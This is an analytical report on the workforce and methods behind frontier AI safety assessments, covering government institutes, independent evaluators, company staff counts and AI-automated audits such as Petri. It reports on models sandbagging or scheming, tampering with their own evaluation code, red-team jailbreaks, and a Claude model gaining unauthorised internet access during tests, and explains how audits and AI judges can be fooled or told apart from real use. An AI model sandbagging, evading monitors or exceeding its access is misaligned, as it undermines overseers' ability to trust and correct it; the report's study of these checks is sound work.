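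*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know. One open question is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters a great deal to UK AISI, which has no regulatory power and depends on companies for access. In April, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing.

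The secrecy also makes the quality of the reviews hard to judge. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. This would take more time and money, which the federation considers manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. But those staff presumably have work already, so the proposal would ease the shortage of testers only if the centres could hire more people or drop other work.

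### The European Commission

Unlike the British and American centres, the European Commission can compel developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents are not enough. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

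The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure is a poor measure of its capacity to test models because it includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. Only one of the office's units specialises in AI safety. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, so outsiders could do much of the technical work. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

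That money could add less testing capacity than it seems to if the contractors already test models for developers or governments, because the Commission would be competing for the same specialists. No count of the Commission's evaluations seems to be public, so we can't yet estimate how many tests per year its new powers will add. Its formal power to evaluate any model is also a poor guide to that number, since it can rely on developers' reports in most cases and run its own tests only in the few that look doubtful.

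### METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio

Independent evaluators publish no comparable totals, so the best available measure is the number of releases for which they describe their work. In 2025, METR published reports on GPT-4.5, on o3 and o4-mini, and on GPT-5, covering three of OpenAI's seven launches that year. It also reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model outside the launch count. In 2026, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, covering three of Anthropic's twelve or more launches. Both counts of METR's work are minimums, but they suggest that it concentrates on the most capable models and does not assess most launches.

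Apollo Research specialises in testing for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them. It published a report on o1 in 2024 and tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its work on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 ended without a formal assessment, so Opus 4.6 would be included in a count of models Apollo had access to but not in a count of completed assessments.

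The work of SecureBio, which tries to prevent biological catastrophes, is even harder to count because AI laboratories can use its tests without its staff. OpenAI lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the benchmarks for GPT-5. A laboratory can run such a test on new models with little further work from SecureBio, so the number of releases tested could rise even if SecureBio hired nobody.

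Evaluators also get different levels of access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model and some of the company's own test results. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for scheming or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). Without that access, an evaluator might need many more runs to tell whether a model is sandbagging or cannot do the task.

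Some of METR's most useful work is checking a company's argument, which does not add to a count of models tested. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

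Anthropic also showed METR examples left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Rerunning published benchmarks would not have revealed this. The review also implies that the work will grow, because limited capabilities will no longer be a good reason for reassurance as models improve. Anthropic will then need stronger evidence about safeguards and alignment, which someone will have to check.

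### Whether outside tests save developers work

Outside tests add people and expertise, but developers must do a good deal of work to support them. NIST says that companies frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff have to prepare these versions and protect them especially well, since a stolen copy would be more dangerous than the public model. OpenAI also arranges for some testers' data not to be stored, and it updates its security controls as models become more capable.

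The work continues after testing ends. OpenAI's standard contract terms require outside researchers to get its written approval before publishing, and OpenAI checks their drafts for confidential information and factual errors. When outsiders reviewed the company's experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An evaluator that relies mainly on a company's information instead of its own tests, as METR did for Mythos 5.1, may save itself time but create more work for the company.

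According to the Congressional Research Service, companies joining the new US framework may face more probing questions from the government about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Even if the government does all the testing, the developer needs staff to answer questions during that time, and they may be the same specialists finishing the company's own assessment.

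Tests can create the most work when they find a flaw. In May 2026, UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The institute shares such findings with companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. Six hours of testing could easily lead to days of repairs and retesting. The developer needed to fix the weakness anyway, so that work can't be attributed to outside testing in the same way as the work of preparing access. But the repairs become urgent when testers find the flaw shortly before a launch.

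There is also evidence that outside evaluators save developers work. A company that uses METR's or SecureBio's tests does not have to design its own. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, along with tools for reading transcripts and deciding when a test has run long enough. The gpt-oss review made a second round of expensive experiments unnecessary.

Finding a flaw early can also prevent a much larger investigation later. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute helps companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. The time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. It is unclear how much of this came from the institute's advice, because companies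 were also strengthening their safeguards on their own. OpenAI has urged US policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, evidently because it values outside testing, though it may have other reasons too, such as wanting one federal tester instead of many state rules.

Outside testing probably increases developers' hours in the weeks before a release. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the tests under its Preparedness Framework, and it still has to run those tests. The clearest benefit of outside testing is better evidence, especially in fields where the developer lacks expertise. In the workload formula, the hours a developer spends hosting outside testers belong in its h, while the testers' own hours belong in a separate calculation for their organisation. Subtracting the testers' hours from the developer's workload would be justified only if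 outside testing had led the developer to drop some of its own tests.

The amount of work it takes a company to host testers also depends on how many of them need separate arrangements. On 5 May 2026, the British and American centres each announced an agreement with Microsoft. If they test a model together, Microsoft may be able to prepare one special version and answer one set of questions. If the unpublished US framework prevents companies from sharing covered models abroad, joint testing will not save them any effort on the models that take the most work to assess.

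## Counting the staff who do the work

No leading AI company is known to publish how many people assess its releases. Outsiders have to estimate this number (N in the workload formula) by combining company-wide headcounts, press counts of "safety staff" and job advertisements. Each source covers a different group of people, and some include many who never assess a release.

### Who counts as an assessor

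Some job titles make it clear that the work is safety assessment. Inference Jobs' *Frontier AI Jobs* lists a Google DeepMind opening in "Frontier Safety Risk Assessment" and an Anthropic opening on its "Frontier Red Team". Other jobs are harder to classify. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was looking for an enforcement analyst to guard against radiological and nuclear misuse. Much of that job presumably concerns models already in use, but Anthropic said it also hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before a launch.

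The table compares two ways of counting staff. The narrow count covers people whose work leads up to a release decision. The broad count adds the people who maintain safeguards and monitor models afterwards.

| Staff | Work on a release | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Build, run and repair tests | All | All |
| Red teamers | Attack the model and its safeguards | All | All |
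| Domain experts | Design and grade tests in fields such as biology | All | All |
| Report writers and reviewers | Write the system card and challenge its conclusions | All | All |
| Safeguards and monitoring staff | Build classifiers, examine alerts, investigate misuse | Only hours spent on testing before release | All |
| Alignment researchers | Some test new models, while others study training methods or theory | Only hours spent on releases | Only hours spent on releases |

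Suppose a company has 200 safety staff. Forty belong to the first four groups. Eighty work on safeguards and spend a quarter of their time on tests before release. The other 80 are alignment researchers. Twenty of them spend an eighth of their time (about six weeks a year) on releases, and the other 60 spend none. The narrow count is then about 63 full-time assessors (40 + 20 + 2.5), and the broad count is about 123 (40 + 80 + 2.5). A newspaper could accurately report 200. Analysts can use either the narrow or the broad count as long as h covers the same work.

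### How fast the companies are growing

A company's total headcount is an upper limit on its number of assessors, and headcount growth is a rough guide to how fast that number is growing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The number comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale. In early February, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson put the total at about 2,000 in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). These figures imply that Anthropic's staff grew 2.65-fold in under eight months, a pace that would multiply it by 4.5 in a year.

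That is probably too high. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. If that was true at the end of September, at least 2,650 of the 5,300 must already have worked there at the start of the year, which is more than Olson's total for February. Olson's number may have been old, since Epoch AI warns that a staff count may have been obtained months before it was reported. Starting from 2,650 gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The longer-term rate is similar. The Information reported 300 employees at Anthropic, apparently in late 2023, and growth from there to 5,300 is about 2.7-fold a year.

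OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, which cites the *Financial Times*. That would have meant adding about 12 employees a day. The Information counted 770 employees at OpenAI in late 2023, so the company's staff slightly more than doubled each year until March 2026. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025) also found that staff numbers at some frontier companies were at least doubling every year.

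There is no comparable recent figure for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) described it as having far more staff than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the comparison is rough because the database behind these counts, Epoch AI's *AI companies*, covers only Google's main AI division. Many of OpenAI's employees do support work that other parts of Google would do for DeepMind, and those parts of Google may also do some of DeepMind's safety work.

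### Published counts of safety staff

The best-known press count comes from a column of 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, counts about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. It puts OpenAI at roughly 200 and xAI at two or three. If the total includes those two numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. Mentat also points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could mean alignment research, red teaming, trust and safety, or policy.

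In July, Anthropic told Axios that it employed "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, which presumably means at least 200. That is hard to reconcile with Olson's low figure from March. Anthropic was growing fast enough to have added many safety staff in between, but it may also have used a wider definition than Olson did.

A survey of the wider field gives much smaller numbers for the companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by the researcher Stephen McAleese, estimated that 604 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety worldwide, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson's figure for OpenAI, from the following year, is about thirteen times McAleese's. Hiring cannot explain much of that gap. McAleese counted teams that advance technical safety research full time, which would have left out most people who build safeguards or write system cards. McAleese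 also counted non-technical staff, but told a reader who questioned that count that it rested on a guess at what fraction of each organisation worked on AI safety.

Most of the 604 do not assess releases. The list includes university groups and institutes that study the theory of intelligent agents. Companies may recruit from this field, but its size is a poor estimate of N.

### What job postings add

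Job advertisements are more up to date than headcounts and show what kind of people a company wants to hire. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open roles at the leading companies by function. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 18. Research made up 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. They do not give a separate share for safety, but they report that OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 per cent of its total. That implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research of all kinds.

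OpenAI seems to have been recruiting more people for safeguards than for safety research. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous analysis of postings collected in May, found 58 openings at OpenAI in trust and safety, about 9 per cent of the company's total. It found six at Google DeepMind in safety and alignment. Around August, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed 28 openings at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic, but its category also includes policy and security. A month earlier, Axios had counted 32 openings at Anthropic for preventing misuse alone.

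Job openings are a poor measure of hiring. As Denain and Hutcheson explain, one advertisement might lead to one hire, ten or none, and a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. An opening can also be for a replacement, which doesn't make the team any larger. Counting openings can also miss some of the most valuable hires, because, as 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* notes, companies may not publicly advertise jobs for people with decades of experience.

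Tracking job postings over time would help with some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, last updated on 25 November. An analyst could use it to count openings with titles such as "red team" or "safeguards" each month and see how long each stayed up. The archive does not cover Google DeepMind.

### A range for each company

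This evidence supports only rough ranges for each of the three companies. The table starts with safety staff of all kinds and applies the proportions from the invented company above, where about 60 per cent of safety staff were in the broad count and 30 per cent in the narrow one.

| Company, 2026 | Safety staff of all kinds | Broad count of assessors | Narrow count of assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
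| OpenAI | 200–600 | 120–360 | 60–180 |
| Anthropic | 200–700 | 120–420 | 60–210 |
| Google DeepMind | 30–170 | 20–100 | 10–50 |

OpenAI's lower figure, 200, is Olson's, and the upper one is higher because Olson may have left out trust and safety staff. OpenAI had about 15 openings for every 100 employees. If the ratio was the same in trust and safety, its 58 openings would imply a staff of about 390. Adding them to Olson's 200 gives roughly 600, or 13 per cent of the company.

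Anthropic's lower figure is the smallest number that "hundreds" can reasonably mean, and its upper figure is OpenAI's 13 per cent applied to 5,300 employees. Google DeepMind's range runs from McAleese's 30 researchers to the 170 people left over in Olson's count. Those 170 include Anthropic's staff, so the true number under Olson's definition must be well below 170. Google DeepMind's range is the least reliable of the three because safety staff elsewhere in Google could push the real total above it.

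These ranges are wide, but even on the broad count, none of the companies is likely to have a thousand assessors. On the narrow count, a leading developer may have no more assessors than the UK AI Security Institute has technical staff (more than 100).

The growth rate is just as uncertain. McAleese estimated that there were about 300 technical safety staff in 2022, so the wider field grew by about 26 per cent a year to 2025. Anthropic's total staff grew by about 150 per cent a year. The number of assessors at the companies probably grew at a rate between these two, because a rising share of openings has gone to sales. The incidents of July 2026 gave companies a strong reason to hire more safety staff, but no count made since then shows whether they did.

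### Why new staff do not add capacity at once

New assessors have to learn the company's tests, tools and standards of evidence, usually from the busiest staff. Suppose a team of 20 hires ten more people, and for the first three months each one does a quarter of an experienced assessor's work and takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. Together the new hires do the work of 2.5 experienced assessors and take up the time of 2.5, so during those months the team of 30 can do no more than the original 20 could, even if a major release is due.

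This matters a lot at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. If its assessors resemble its other employees, about half of them have worked there for less than nine months. The team's headcount from three to six months earlier may therefore measure its present capacity better than its current headcount does.

Hiring experienced people shortens the delay. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that junior roles made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew, and that hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgement. But experienced assessors are scarce. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a June 2026 survey of openings at safety organisations, found that only 11 of 69 roles stated a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four. Few people can have four years' experience of assessing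 frontier models, because hardly anyone was doing that work in 2022. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team opening offered between $320,000 and $850,000 a year, which also suggests a shortage.

Companies can also add assessors by transferring employees from other work. Anthropic moved staff to security after its incidents in the summer. People who already know the company's systems need less training, but a transfer may last only until the emergency is over, and it doesn't appear in any public headcount.

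### Contractors and outside red teamers

Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff, so its figures should leave out most of the outsiders who help with assessments. Outsiders could have spent about 1,100 hours in total on the exercises described earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and they spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Together, these visible hours equal the work of only a little more than one full-time employee, at 1,800 hours a year.

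The total leaves out expert graders, contractors such as Faculty.ai, and the specialists who red-teamed Opus 4.6 on biological weapons. Even if the true figure were five times as high, it would equal only about six full-time staff. Companies use outsiders mainly to get knowledge they need for a few days at a time, such as how to rebuild a virus, and to have safeguards tested by people who don't already know how the safeguards work.

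Contractors matter more when comparing companies. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people who label and produce training data, a job that other companies tend to outsource or advertise less openly. If one developer employs its graders and another pays a contractor for the same work, the first will appear to have more assessors even though both get the same number of hours of grading.

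### Departures in 2026

The most public losses were at OpenAI. On 1 October, the company said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI has not given enough detail for outsiders to judge which account is right.

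David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Some of these people may not have assessed releases, and nobody publishes a full count of departures.

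Three people are only 1.5 per cent of Olson's 200, but they can be hard to replace. Korbak said he was told he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. A new employee would need time to build the same contacts and knowledge.

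The dismissals could also affect the staff who remain. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If employees now seek permission before answering an outside evaluator's questions, the same number of people will complete fewer reviews.

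## Estimating how much of the work AI does

A company that cannot hire assessors fast enough can give more of the work to AI. No company is known to publish the share of assessment hours that AI has taken over (a in the workload formula), but system cards describe many of the tasks AI does. These descriptions at least show where people still have to spend their time.

### What AI does at each stage

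The table draws mainly on Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool in the first row, which turns a researcher's description of a behaviour into test scenarios.

| Task | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test items | Bloom wrote scenarios for a chosen behaviour | Wrote most of the 1,600 or so scenarios for the Opus 5 audit |
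| Running tests | Nearly all automated runs, including up to 200 attacks on each of 40 coding scenarios | Took part in biology trials |
| Fixing test code | Opus 4.6 debugged the software that tested it | Directed the work |
| Grading | Scored every audit conversation on several dozen qualities | Wrote scoring rules, graded biology reports |
| Reading transcripts | Summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, read about 400 in full | Reviewed the summaries, checked notable claims, read hundreds of transcripts |
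| Behaviour audits | Carried out about 3,200 sessions for Opus 5 | Chose what to look for, interpreted the scores |
| Drafting the card | Mythos 5 reviewed a near-final section | Revised the section |
| Judging the evidence | Supplied measurements and summaries | Decided whether the model had crossed a danger threshold |
| Signing off | Nothing | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided |

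AI now does nearly all the work that grows with the number of test runs. Much of the remaining human work is deciding what to test. Researchers spent many person-days thinking up scenarios for the Opus 4.6 audit, and the list of about 770 has since doubled. Bloom can write scenarios itself, but researchers then have to check that the scenarios capture the intended behaviour. Gupta and colleagues call this checking the most hands-on phase.

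AI can also read far more transcripts than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading those at ten minutes each would take one person about 850 years of full-time work. As with the audit conversations for Opus 4.6, those years do not count as labour saved.

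Anthropic's first search, in July, was less thorough. It relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases, but it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the fourth case in the omitted transcripts.

The best-documented use of AI in drafting is as a reviewer. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the alignment section for Opus 5 and access to many internal Slack channels, then asked whether the section misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 found the section honest but identified two main shortfalls: the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and it understated how often the model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 and its August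 risk report also contain reviews by Claude. If nobody did this check before, the AI review improves the documents but doesn't save any hours.

### How Petri audits a model

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, has since taken over its development to keep it independent of any AI company. An audit has five steps:

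1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to test. One built-in seed concerns flattery of a user who is having a manic episode.
2. An AI model called the auditor plans the test. It invents a user, writes the background instructions for the model under test (the target) and makes up any tools the target needs.
3. The auditor converses with the target for up to 30 turns, playing the user and inventing the tools' results. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
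4. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in qualities, citing the messages that support each score.
5. Researchers read the most worrying conversations, check that the audit worked as intended, and rewrite seeds that led the auditor astray.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and ran each one twice per model, with a different auditor each time. Judges from three companies then scored all of each model's 362 transcripts, for a total of 1,086 judgements per model.

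Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says a full audit takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", meaning fees for using the models, but gives no dollar figure. With about 170 seeds and up to 30 turns each, an audit can take up to about 5,100 turns. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor usually does most of the computing because it processes the full conversation at every turn.

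Anthropic says a researcher can use Petri to test an idea with "only minutes of hands-on effort". That figure doesn't include building a good set of seeds, which takes much longer. When Petri's developers write seeds, they spend most of their time thinking up behaviours and situations. They then test drafts on several models, read the transcripts and revise.

Simulated audits are also still easy to tell from real use. When Anthropic asked an AI judge to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, it chose Petri's simulated coding session over a real one only 4.6 per cent of the time. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8 per cent; 50 per cent would mean the judge could not tell them apart. Someone has to select and prepare that material, so greater realism takes some staff time.

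### How well AI judges agree with people

The clearest published comparison of AI scoring with human judgement is for Bloom, which is now integrated with Petri. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, so the judge is most reliable on clear cases.

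The same team refined the judge's instructions and scored the transcripts, so other people might agree with the judge less. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared AI ratings of text summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation reached 0.55 with the experts but never exceeded 0.053 with the crowdworkers. A company that reports high agreement with "humans" should therefore say who they were.

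Checks of this kind are often small. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had a person check three AI judges on ten audits each. One judge agreed with the person on seven of its ten, and the researchers concluded that the person had misread the scoring rules. They say the samples can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but cannot give a precise error rate. Seven out of ten is consistent with a true agreement rate between about 35 and 93 per cent.

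Even accurate scores need interpretation. When Anthropic tested its audit on models it had deliberately misaligned, scores alone did not separate some of the dangerous models from merely unreliable ones, so people had to read the transcripts. While developing Petri 2.0, researchers made the scenarios more realistic, and several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers found that this was probably because some models had not noticed the better-hidden temptations, rather than because their behaviour had improved.

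The auditor can fail too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives. The paper also left two sets of results out of its main statistical analysis because GPT-5.6, acting as the auditor, had refused to run some of the tests of harmful compliance. Meridian Labs recommends checking for failed audits before comparing scores, since a low score may mean only that the auditor got stuck.

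### Savings that come from reuse

A second assessment takes less work than the first even if AI does none of it, because the test code, scenarios and scoring rules already exist. About 70 per cent of the safety test headings in the Opus 5 card carried over from Opus 4.8, so reuse probably saves a lot of work, and this saving is easy to mistake for the effect of automation.

Suppose again that a test takes 200 hours to build and 10 to run, so the first assessment takes 210 hours and the next takes 10. If AI then halves the running time to 5 hours, someone who compares 210 with 5 will credit AI with a 98 per cent saving. But reusing the test saved 200 of those hours, and AI saved only 5, half of the running time. In the workload formula, reuse lowers h, the hours per review, and only the 5 hours saved by AI count towards a.

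Reuse has limits because old and new scores are comparable only if the scoring stays the same. Anthropic updates its audit criteria for each generation of models, then reruns the older models with the same auditor and judge. Rerunning them mostly takes computing power, but staff have to write the new criteria.

### Testing Claude Opus 4.6 under time pressure

Of the tasks AI helps with, fixing test code has caused the most concern. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card that staff had used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the software meant to measure its capabilities.

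Anthropic expected the problem to grow. It wrote that as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model for tasks that affect whether the results can be trusted. The company said it was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

For Opus 4.6 itself, Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant. It believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if it relied on any results from software that Opus 4.6 had repaired.

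The capability results are somewhat reassuring, because a model hiding its abilities would have lowered its scores, and Opus 4.6 reached the top of many tests. This reasoning doesn't apply to tests of behaviour, where a deceptive model would aim for a good result just as an honest one would, so tests by outsiders are better evidence there. In a brief test using its own tasks, UK AISI found no research sabotage by Opus 4.6.

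Zvi Mowshowitz was less comfortable with the arrangement, describing most of the card as "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans" and pointing out that outside testers had only days. Mowshowitz thought releasing Opus 4.6 was probably fine, but that the same procedures could not be trusted to reveal a good reason to hold back a future Opus 5. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also objected to how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done, and thought Anthropic had weak grounds for ruling out AI Safety Level 4.

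"Minimal or no supervision" seems too strong a description of the whole card, since experts graded the biology trials and staff read the worst audit transcripts. But the critics' broader worry has gained support. The fourth case Anthropic found in August dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A serious event during testing thus went unnoticed for about seven months, well past the model's release, though the case is not evidence that Opus 4.6 tampered with its tests.

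For the Opus 5 audit, Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.8 and a Mythos model as investigators and Mythos 5 as the judge. Keeping the tested model out of these roles removes the most direct conflict of interest, but models from one company may still share blind spots. That is a good reason to include judges from other companies, as Anthropic did when it ran Petri on Opus 4.6.

### The limit on output per person

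People will have to do some assessment work however good AI becomes. A trial of how much a model helps biologists needs biologists to take part, and Anthropic's policy requires named people to approve its risk reports. People do other work only because companies do not yet trust AI with it, so that part could shrink. It could also grow, as it did when Anthropic relied more on staff judgement because its tests were saturated.

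Suppose that an assessment takes 1,000 hours and that people must do 30 per cent of the work. If AI does the rest without taking up any staff time, people still spend 300 hours, so the same team can complete at most 3.3 times as many assessments (1,000 ÷ 300), however good the AI is. The limit would be 2 times as many if people had to do half the work, and 10 times as many if they had to do a tenth. The 30 per cent is only an example, and no public evidence establishes the true share.

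Checking AI's work lowers the gain further. The next table starts with the 300 human hours and adds different amounts of time for checking the 700 hours of work that AI has taken over.

| Checking per 100 hours of automated work | Human hours left | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3.3 times |
| 10 hours | 370 | 2.7 times |
| 25 hours | 475 | 2.1 times |
| 50 hours | 650 | 1.5 times |

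The value of a should be net of the time people spend checking AI's work. In the third row, AI does 70 per cent of the original work, but checking it takes people 175 hours, so a is only 52.5 per cent.

Automated tests are easy to run in large numbers, which also gives staff more to check. Anthropic's main audit grew from about 2,400 sessions for Opus 4.6 to 3,200 for Opus 5. If staff read a tenth of the sessions at ten minutes each, their reading time would rise from 40 hours to 53. Staff can avoid the increase by reading a smaller share, but then they are more likely to miss rare problems.

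*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) includes a formula for when an AI judge is worth using. Suppose assessors want to estimate the rate θ at which a model misbehaves, with an acceptable standard error of τ. If people label a random sample of conversations themselves, they need θ(1 − θ) ÷ τ² labels. With an AI judge, they still have to label some conversations to learn how often the judge is wrong. If the judge costs nothing to run, they need A ÷ τ² labels, where A grows with the uncertainty the judge's errors create. The judge therefore saves human work only if A is smaller than θ(1 − θ).

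For a model that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time and a standard error of one percentage point, people working alone need 900 labels. At five minutes each, that is 75 hours. A good judge with an A of 0.03 reduces this to 300 labels, or 25 hours. A poor one with an A of 0.12 increases it to 1,200, so the assessors would do better without it. When running the judge also costs money, the condition becomes stricter:

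**(√A + √(r × D))² < θ(1 − θ)**

Here r is the cost of one AI decision divided by the cost of one human label, and D reflects the uncertainty that remains because the judge also evaluates only a limited number of conversations. The formula leaves out the cost of any extra screening and of running the judge on the conversations that people label.

### Measured time savings

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much time AI saves in a full safety assessment. Gupta and colleagues needed only "a few days" to design and generate four evaluations covering 16 models, but they did not time a team doing the same work by hand. Anthropic's mention of "minutes" for Petri also describes the tool and does not come from an experiment.

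Anthropic comes closest to giving a total in the Opus 5 card, which says the alignment assessment took "many person-days of expert time". Substantial human work therefore remains even with heavy automation, but without a number, or a comparable figure for an earlier model, readers can't tell whether the human hours are rising or falling. A fair test would have two teams assess the same model, one with AI help and one without, and record how many hours each team spent, including checking, and which real problems it found.

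## Checking whether assessors are falling behind

Companies can keep hours and staff numbers private, but an overloaded team usually finishes late, drops tests or complains. Each of these signs can have other causes, so an analyst also needs evidence that distinguishes a shortage of assessors from, say, a decision to launch quickly.

### How a busy team runs out of time

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a team can cope well for a long time and then fall behind quickly. Its basic model has a single server, here an assessment team, that handles jobs one at a time in the order they arrive. Jobs arrive at random and vary in length. Utilisation (ρ) is the share of the team's available hours that the incoming work takes up. If S is the average working time per job, then:

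**Average time to completion = S ÷ (1 − ρ)**

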